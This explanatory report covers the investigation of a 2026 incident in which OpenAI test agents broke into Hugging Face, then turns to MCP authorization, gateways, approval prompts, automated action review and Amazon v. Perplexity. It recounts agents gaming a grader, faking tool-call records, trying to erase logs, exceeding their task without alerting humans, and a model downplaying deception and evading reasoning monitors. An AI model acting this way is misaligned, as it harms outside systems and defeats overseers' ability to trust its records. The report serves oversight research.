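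A newer rule addresses that failure more directly. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, staff seem to have needed a reason to stop a run. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into surrounding infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products. A developer who tests the bare model and sells it inside a stricter harness is, in effect, testing one agent and selling another. OpenAI watched the bare version less closely, even though it was more dangerous.

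### Too much to read

OpenAI stored most of what investigators later needed, but nobody read it in time, and reading it afterwards was difficult. The METR team spent six days at OpenAI with roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have AI agents do most of the reading.

The AI reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. The other, an unreleased research model, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it played down a plainly deceptive act. The team did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. An investigator using a different developer's model would have had one less reason to doubt the reader's account.

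Hugging Face had tried to use commercial models for its own analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says that this let it do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Its later technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which it rebuilt from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service. Its account of the attack therefore relied partly on logs that the agents happened not to delete.

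### What the reasoning revealed

A log of actions can show that an agent entered Hugging Face, but it contains little evidence of the agent's reasons. The investigators relied on the stored chains of thought to understand those.

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software to break into and a hidden text, called a flag, to retrieve as proof. Some tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents found a way to work out the flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the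 flags and passed.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. METR interprets the agents' motives differently. An AI classifier labelled about 60 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as mainly seeking information about the grader, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. OpenAI's August summary comes closer to METR's account, noting that many agents carried on because of what they believed about the grader, but OpenAI's technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

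The difference affects the remedy. A developer worried about stolen answers would hide them better, but that would not have stopped agents that already had them. Telling agents how their work will be graded, or giving them an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, might have done more.

The reasoning also showed that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

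### False entries in the transcripts

The two August accounts disagree most noticeably about tampering. OpenAI writes that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records, but that the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records did not affect the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which agents had successfully faked a tool call. These transcripts showed either a different command from the one the system ran or a result that the command had not produced.

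Both statements could be true. OpenAI's monitors may read a different record from the transcripts METR received, or OpenAI may have meant that nobody changed an entry after the system wrote it. The second explanation would fit METR's own finding of no successful edits after the fact. Neither OpenAI nor METR explains the difference, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

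METR's finding is worrying even though every fake it found was a small, obvious test. A tamper-evident log would not have revealed the fakes, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. They were detectable because the steps needed to set them up appeared in the transcript and the agents wrote about their success in their reasoning. Investigators could therefore use the chain of thought as a second record to check the tool calls. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler fakes.

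METR's independence had limits. It took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and limited it to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions.

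The agreed scope was a more serious restriction, because it covered only June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's own detection and response. METR therefore did not examine who knew about the message board in May, or why the run continued after the June alert. The public has only OpenAI's account of those facts, although the company's outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

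### Scoring the records

A year before the incident, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) listed what developers and deployers should keep so that investigators can find out why an agent caused harm. The paper divides causes into three kinds: how developers built and trained the system, the situation the agent was in, and the agent's errors in handling the task. The Hugging Face incident had all three kinds. Training had rewarded persistence and cooperation, many tasks were impossible, and the agents were wrong about the grader.

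Their list covers activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table compares the list's main items with what OpenAI held and what it let METR use.

| Information | Held by OpenAI | Available to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning text | Yes | Yes, in about 1,300 transcripts |
| Actions and results | Yes, with small gaps and some fakes | Mostly |
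| Times and identifiers | Partly | Start and end times for each run; METR estimated the rest |
| Training history | Yes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Access to run the model | Locked away after the incident | No, for the main model |
| Tools and their state | Partly | A copy of the main July board, but not the earlier ones |

OpenAI does well on the items that are usually hardest to get, such as reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rarely contain it, because companies treat it as sensitive. OpenAI does worse on more ordinary items such as timestamps, which would have taken almost no effort to record on every entry. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times itself and checked its estimates against exact times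 for 20 tool calls.

In the July 5 repair, OpenAI preserved the damaged service's storage, but the rebuild cleared the working message board. METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the rest contained no critical steps.

### Locking down the model

Because OpenAI held the only copies of the research model's weights, it could withdraw the model completely. By July 23 it had shut down the workloads using this family of models and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. But on July 29 it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, so keeping track of every copy was hard even on its own machines.

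Locking the weights also made the investigation harder. METR could not question the main model or rerun it in the same situation, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Ezell and colleagues recommend secure programs that let investigators run the exact version involved. That seems compatible with locking the weights if the developer keeps one isolated copy for investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has since called for outside experts to have this kind of access after serious incidents.

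### Why readable reasoning may not last

Much of this reconstruction was possible only because the models reasoned in readable text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, urges developers to preserve this property and calls it fragile. Models reason in words because of how developers currently build and train them. A developer could switch to a design that reasons in internal numbers nobody can read, and more training aimed only at correct results could make the text drift away from ordinary language. The paper recommends that developers measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and consider this when deciding how to train models and whether to release them.

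Trying to improve a model's written reasoning directly can make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalizing a model for thinking about cheating could lead it to hide the thought and still cheat. They also caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

The agents in July made almost no effort to disguise their reasoning, though they worked hard to fake their tool calls. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests they may have been this open because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models had never learned to expect a grader to read them. If that is right, the best record in the case depended on that training choice. OpenAI now plans to use more graders that judge how a model completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. If those graders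 read the reasoning, they could teach future models to write it to score well.

The July 2026 transcripts were still clear enough to reveal plans, doubts and motives, but they were full of private shorthand, and METR marked several passages it could not interpret. Later that year, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In October, OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

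### Records that outsiders could not see

OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack only one day after discovering it, but took longer to release details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published the report on August 26. OpenAI alone decided how long the report would take and what to leave out, though five weeks is not unreasonable for an investigation of this size.

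Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in and had its own logs to compare. The Australian government was in a weaker position. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Until September, the government could not ask OpenAI for any records it held, because it did not know about the breach.

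## The Model Context Protocol and control over tool calls

A company that wants to stop a harmful tool call before it runs needs a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Many companies now connect the two through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in November 2024. Before then, every AI vendor had its own incompatible way of connecting agents to a company's systems, according to Duraphe in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*.

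MCP spread quickly. Its July 2026 release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main programming kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP projects between November 2024 and February 2026. But among the 70 public agent projects that Wei studied in March 2026, the dominant design was still a tool registry inside the harness, and MCP was only emerging.

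### One tool call, from model to server and back

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example connects its refund agent to the payment company through MCP. The harness contains a client, the part that communicates using the protocol. The shop also runs an MCP server, a small program that offers the payment company's functions as tools. A refund then takes six steps.

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts.
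2. The harness gives the model this list along with the employee's request. The model proposes a call: refund 40 dollars on order 4417.
3. The harness decides whether to go ahead. It can ask the employee, check a policy, or do neither.
4. The client sends the call to the server with an access token, a credential that the server can check.
5. The server checks the token and contacts the payment company with a separate credential. The specification forbids it to pass on the client's token.
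6. The server returns the result, and the harness adds it to the text that the model reads next.

The protocol standardises the messages in steps 1, 4 and 6. Step 3, where a company would most want a check, happens inside the harness and is not visible through MCP. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

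The server has some control too. If the token doesn't cover refunds, the server can refuse the call and name the missing permission, and the client can ask the user to grant it. Under the July 2026 release, the server can also reply that it needs confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this before an agent runs a query that would delete data. But the answer comes from the client, so the server has to rely on the harness to get it from a person.

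### What came after launch

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) set out principles of consent at launch that require the harness to obtain the user's explicit agreement before it invokes any tool. The same page states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and it lists no authorization framework. Later releases added one in stages.

| Release | Changes that affect control over tool calls |
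|---|---|
| November 2024 | A common format for tools, principles of consent, basic logging |
| March 2025 | A first authorization framework; labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one server; servers can ask the user for information during a call |
| November 2025 | Permissions that the user can grant in steps, as a task needs them |
| July 2026 | Tool names visible to gateways; conventions for tracing; stricter checks on who issued a token; logging deprecated |

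The authorization framework in Model Context Protocol's March 2025 change list uses OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. OAuth lets a user give a program a token instead of a password. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read files". The June 2025 change list requires the client to state which server each token is for, because otherwise a malicious server could collect a token and use it somewhere else. The November 2025 change list adds incremental permissions, so an agent can start with read access and ask for more only when it needs it, for example to issue a refund.

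According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the July 2026 changes to authorization clarify how long-established OAuth practice applies to agents and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. This is probably good, since many companies already have staff who know how to run OAuth systems.

The Model Context Protocol's support for tracing came late, and it is weak because it does not require anyone to keep a record. The protocol's July 2026 change list documents a convention for including a trace identifier in a request. This code lets an investigator match the harness's entry for a call with the server's entry for the same call. The same release removed the protocol's session numbers so that any copy of a server can handle any request. An auditor who used those numbers to group an agent's calls now needs the trace identifier or some other marker that the developer chose to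 add.

The deprecation of logging is less serious than it sounds, because the old feature let a server send diagnostic messages to the client, which is closer to a debugging log than an audit record. It will keep working for at least a year, and the project recommends replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software. Duraphe's broader complaint still holds, because a company can adopt MCP in full and be unable to find out after an incident what its agent did and who authorized it.

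### What implementers still decide

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) keeps authorization optional. It recommends that a server running on the same machine as the agent not use the framework and instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file. Clients are advised but not required to give their name with each request, and the client's developer chooses that name. The server's developer supplies the labels that mark a tool as harmless, and a Model Context Protocol draft from June 2026 tells harnesses to treat those labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

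Scopes are also coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "send email" does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. Similarly, a token that allows refunds would allow a refund of $40 or $4,000 unless the server, or something in front of it, checks the amount.

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a large organization that left these choices to each team. Within a year it had dozens of MCP servers. Some had no authentication because their developers considered them internal, and others shared a single key among all callers. To find out which user had invoked which tool the previous Tuesday, and on whose behalf, staff had to combine incompatible logs from a dozen systems. When an employee left, someone had to contact every server team.

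### Three ways to wire the same agent

The effect of these choices is easiest to see a month after something goes wrong. Suppose the shop runs five support agents and learns on 3 April that one of them refunded 900 dollars on 3 March to someone who had bought nothing. All three versions below use the same model and instructions.

In the simplest version, the payment company's key is stored in the agent's environment. The agent has a command shell, a tool that runs any command it is given, and issues refunds by writing commands that contact the payment company directly.

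In another version, the shop removes the key and the shell and gives the agents an MCP server with a refund tool. All five agents share the same token.

The most elaborate version puts a gateway between the agents and the server to check every tool call. Each agent signs in to the gateway under its own identity and receives a token that lasts fifteen minutes, covers only the tools the agent needs, and identifies the employee it is working for.

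| | What an overseer can learn | What they can restrict | What they can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key and shell** | The amount, time and key, from the payment company; the agent's commands, if the harness kept them | Whatever limits the payment company offers for that key | The key, which breaks every other program that uses it |
| **Server, shared token** | The order and amount of each refund, if the server logs them, but not which agent asked | The refund tool, with one cap for all five agents | The token, which stops all five |
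| **Gateway, token for each agent** | The agent, employee, tool and inputs, if the gateway logs them | Tools and caps for each agent separately | One agent's access, within fifteen minutes |

The shared token is a large improvement on the shell because the server handles only refunds, so the shop can cap them in one place. The gateway mainly adds attribution and the ability to suspend one agent while the other four keep working. Surapani and colleagues recommend having "suspended" and "retired" states separate from deletion, so that cutting off an agent doesn't erase the records about it.

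Kumar and colleagues built a gateway of this kind, and it now serves an entire workforce. An ordinary OAuth token names only one party, so the gateway exchanges it for a token that names both the user and the agent acting for them. For ordinary users, the gateway keeps the real tokens and gives the client only a session reference, which the client can't use to contact the mail system directly. The gateway also prevents an unattended program from obtaining a token that would let it act as a particular person.

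This is the builders' own account of their system. Some systems behind the gateway accept only a single permanent key or a shared service account, so their logs show the same account whoever made the request. Only the gateway's log connects those requests to a person, and the company has no independent record to check it against in an audit.

### Why every action has to pass the checkpoint

A gateway works only if it has what computer security calls complete mediation, which means that the system checks every attempted access at the point of use. For agents, every consequential action must pass through the gateway in a form it can interpret.

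A developer can fail to meet the first half of that condition by leaving another route open. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for controlling delegation between agents, states that a model cannot get around its gateway by producing different text, because an action the gateway rejects never reaches the system behind it. That is true if the gateway is the only way to reach that system. If the agent's shell can reach a payment key, as in the first refund example, the agent can bypass the gateway, and the gateway's log will show no sign of it.

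When an agent uses a general-purpose tool, a checkpoint can record the exact command but almost nothing about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command authorizes whatever code is in that file, which the agent may have written a minute earlier.

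A browser causes the same difficulty even when it runs through MCP. The checkpoint sees a request to open a page or click a button, and has to work out that the button issues a refund. (Whether an agent should have to identify itself to the websites it uses is a separate dispute, and the subject of a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity.)

Developers won't give up shells and browsers, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from them. But they can run the shell in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no credentials and no network access except through the gateway. The agent can then run any code, but it can affect the outside world only through requests that the gateway can inspect. As OpenAI's July incident showed, an agent may escape through a service that the sandbox is allowed to use, so the few permitted connections need the most attention.

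### Where a company decides and where it enforces

Security engineers separate the policy decision point, which decides whether a rule allows an action, from the policy enforcement point, which lets the action through or stops it. The shop might keep the rule "refunds above 100 dollars need a manager's approval" in a central policy service. The gateway sends each proposed refund to that service and forwards it only if the service approves. To raise the limit to 150 dollars, the shop edits that one rule and doesn't need to change the agents.

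*Bounded Agents* uses this arrangement and adds a rule for delegation. Each time one agent passes work to another, the gateway narrows what the recipient may do. If an agent that can issue refunds asks a second agent to summarise complaints, the second agent should be allowed only to read messages.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) puts both functions at the server that owns the tool. Each server verifies for itself that a call fits the user's task, and signed messages carry data between servers. Nobody has to trust a central gateway, since a compromised proxy has no more power than a compromised agent. However, coverage is uneven because a server is unprotected if its owner doesn't install the software, which is roughly the situation Kumar and colleagues were trying to escape. A company that controls all its own servers will probably do better with a central policy, while a tool provider that serves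 strangers' agents has good reason to enforce its own.

Neither arrangement prevents prompt injection. In this attack, a customer's email might contain hidden text telling the agent to refund a different account. The resulting call has a valid token and a permitted amount, and the payment server can't detect that the instruction came from the email. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the decision to allow a call to depend on where the content behind the request came from, as well as whose authority it uses.

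The other problem is that calls can each be permitted but cause harm together. For example, forty refunds of 90 dollars can each pass a 100-dollar cap. A running total would catch that, but it is much harder to write a rule that stops an agent from reading a confidential file with one permitted tool and emailing it with another. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

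### Approval prompts

Asking a person before each action is also mediation, with the user as the decision point and the harness as the enforcement point. Most coding agents have put MCP's principle of consent into practice this way. The agent proposes a command, and the developer clicks "approve" or "deny".

Developers approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August 2026. These rates alone are weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts concern harmless commands, most of which a careful reviewer would also approve. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also has a high approval rate, of about 99 per cent.

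An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the fall in refusals during long sessions is what one would expect from fatigue and is hard to explain by low stakes alone.

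Experience and conscientiousness don't seem to stop developers from approving actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than other developers, perhaps because heavy users hear about more of them.

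Many developers stop answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Among active command-line users, 43 per cent had written rules that let the agent run any Python or similar script without asking, which in effect approves everything. In the study of 290 file-damage reports, automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 cases.

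*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make decisions about agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This weakens approvals as evidence, since a log entry that reads "approved by user, 14:01" may show only that a person had the chance to stop the call.

### The move to automatic review

Both leading developers have responded by letting a model review the actions. OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Anthropic made its equivalent, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In October, it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

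*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the OpenAI system with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under the old system. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

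Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds the tools' output because an attacker would hide instructions there. The reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that were also shown to the paid testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and missed only six that testers caught.

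The reviewer did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted, and the reviewer let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. It has to guess, for example, whether a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work wants its history deleted too. The sample is small, but Anthropic calls the 17 per cent figure "the honest number" and says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

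Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The difference may not be due to the mode, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it does not give the rate of harm across all sessions.

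Automatic review is better than review by a tired person or no review at all, but in some ways worse than review by an attentive person. It also changes how failures are distributed, because developers make different mistakes from one another, while a blind spot in one company's automatic reviewer is present in every session. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

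No person approved most of these actions, so the audit log should also name the reviewing model, its version and the rules it applied. The log often can't include the reason for a decision. In the design Anthropic described, a fast filter clears most of the actions it receives with a one-word answer, and the reviewer writes out its reasoning only for those the filter flags.

People exercise judgement when the question is worth asking. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. Users may carefully consider three approval requests in 10,000 actions, but they will not do so for 720. This suggests using sandboxes and automatic review for routine actions, and saving human approval for plans and the few actions that would be hard to undo.

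An agent also has to keep respecting a refusal after it is given. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had denied several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Both companies want agents to look for a safer route after a refusal, and both halt an agent after repeated refusals. Claude Code does so after three in a row or twenty in a session. Before it is halted, the agent therefore has several attempts at finding a route that nobody thought to block.

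### Objections to gateways

Delay is the least serious objection to checking tool calls. Measurements of Aegis showed that a rule-based check adds milliseconds to a step that already takes seconds. Review by a model takes longer, so Anthropic skips it for reading files and for edits inside the project, where the developer can reverse a mistake.

A gateway failure can also stop every agent. *Bounded Agents* accepts this risk and denies all actions when it can't reach its evidence store. Running several copies of the gateway helps, and the July 2026 version of MCP makes that easier because any copy can handle any request. But copies don't protect against a bad rule, such as a refund cap set to zero by mistake, because every copy will enforce it.

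Strict control may also lead employees to run agents that their organization can't see. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", which employees run with borrowed keys and never register. They propose making the official route less work than the unofficial one. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes one such feature, which lets an administrator approve a connection once and gives it to employees when they first log in.

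The most troubling objection is that whoever runs the gateway can see everything that passes through it and holds employees' access tokens. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues built stores tokens for mail, calendars and documents, so an intruder who took it over could read all of them. The operator could also study what each employee asks an agent to do. Defenders of the gateway can fairly reply that without it, the same tokens would be scattered across hundreds of laptops, where nobody could monitor or cancel them. But attackers do target such intermediaries, and Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* warns that a malicious client can exploit a badly built proxy to gain access without the user's consent.

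A company can reduce how much the gateway needs to read. Since July 2026, the tool's name has been sent in a header outside the message body, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call by name without reading the body. For example, it could block the refund tool for an agent that only answers questions. But it also needs the amount to enforce a 100-dollar cap, and it has to read an email to judge whether the email gives away private information.

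## Amazon v. Perplexity and the identity of agents on the web

A company can put a gateway in front of its own agents because it issues their credentials, but a public website has no such control over the agents that strangers send to it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop on Amazon from the user's signed-in account. Amazon's main complaint is that the agent doesn't identify itself.

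### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's answer

Every browser sends a user-agent string, a short text naming the browser, with its requests. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so that the agent looked like a person using Chrome. In the complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon accuses Perplexity of having "purposely configured" the software this way and compares the result to trespass, committed with "code rather than a lockpick".

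The shared string is weak evidence of deception on its own. Comet uses the open-source code behind Chrome, and so does Brave, which sends Chrome's string to make its users harder to single out. Amazon has a better point about Perplexity's refusal to label the Assistant separately. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, Amazon asked for a string that would have let it identify and block the Assistant, and Perplexity declined to use one.

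Perplexity answers that the Assistant acts for the user, and compares it to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" and argued on appeal that a win for Amazon would let any platform block agents regardless of what its users wanted. Amazon replies that the Assistant does much more than fill in forms, and that Perplexity itself has compared it to an efficient human shopper. Amazon is right about the difference, because autofill enters details the user has already chosen, while the Assistant decides what to click next. But a human shopper doesn't usually have to tell the store that they are running an errand for a friend.

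### The rulings so far

In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts and delete the data it had collected (Search Engine Land, *Court restricts Perplexity's AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*). The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and threw it out on August 4.

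*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the opinion in detail. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that only a person can "access" a computer under the Act. They then had to decide whether that person was the user or Perplexity.

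The answer depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to click. The browser then carries it out from the user's computer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others pointed out in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the court found that both companies described the system the same way. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with Perplexity's help. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

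The decision does not give agents a right to hide their identity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the ruling covers only the computer-access laws, depends on the facts of the case, and leaves open claims under contract and tort law. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners must be able to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

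The case is now back in the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a lot, because the August ruling rested on an agreed description of what Comet's parts do.

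The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, with a notice that an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that those conditions require an agent to identify itself with a piece of text in its web requests. Amazon says Muse does not do this and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and uses them without seeing them.

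Unlike Comet, Muse runs on Meta's infrastructure, where each user's agent has its own virtual machine, an isolated software computer. If a court gives weight to whose computer contacts Amazon, Meta would be in a weaker position than Perplexity, even if both agents make the same purchase for the same customer. That would give developers a legal reason to run agents on users' machines, where outsiders usually have the least ability to see or stop them.

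### Four things an identifier might show

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy running shoes for under 120 dollars. The store might want to know whether the visitor is an agent, so that it can limit how fast the visitor loads pages. It might also want to know which software is visiting, because one version has a fault that orders everything twice, and who operates the agent, so that it can call someone about the duplicate orders. Finally, it might want to know whom the agent acts for and whether that person agreed to the purchase.

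Comet uses the shopper's own account, so Amazon knows whose account is making a purchase but not whether the owner asked for it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is mostly about whether the visitor is an agent and, if so, which one. It is also not obvious who operates Comet's agent, since Perplexity's servers choose each click and the user's computer carries it out.

A user-agent string can contain the first three answers, but it doesn't prove them, because any program, including a fraudster's, can send the string that Chrome or Comet uses.

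### How a signed request works

A digital signature makes such a claim hard to forge. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to adapt signing to bots and agents. The procedure has five steps.

1. The operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key.
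2. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software writes a short statement that names the store's site, the time, an expiry time and the key. It signs the statement with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The store fetches the public key from the operator's website. It can keep a copy for later visits.
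5. The store checks the signature against the statement and the public key. If they match, it knows that the holder of the private key signed this statement, and it can decide whether to serve the page.

A toy version of RSA, an older signature method, shows why the check works. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose the statement reduces to the code 4. The operator raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The store raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the code. If somebody changes the statement so that its code becomes 5, the signature 16 no longer matches. (Anyone can break this toy by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11 and working out the private key from that. Real keys use vastly larger numbers or other methods.)

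The statement names the site and an expiry time, so a thief who copies the signature can't use it at a different store and can use it at this one only until it expires. But the signature protects only what the statement includes. If the statement leaves out the contents of the order, the store can't use the signature to check whether someone changed the order on the way.

A valid signature identifies the operator, or more exactly whoever controls the website that publishes the key. It shows that the visitor is an agent if the operator uses that key only for agents. It shows which software is visiting only if the operator gives each product its own key or adds a signed label. Using one key for all products would hide which agent had acted, as with OpenAI's shared credential. The signature does not show whom the agent works for. It also does not make the operator trustworthy, since a fraudster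 can register a website and publish a key in an afternoon.

Signing is awkward for agents that run on users' machines. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of Comet, users could extract it and sign whatever they liked. But the Assistant already contacts Perplexity's servers for instructions, so the servers could send a signature with the instruction for the next click. Perplexity would learn little beyond what it already sees in the screenshots. If an agent ran entirely on its user's machine, the user would have to hold a key, and the store would have to decide whether to trust a key from someone it doesn't know.

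### Delegation tokens and agent IDs

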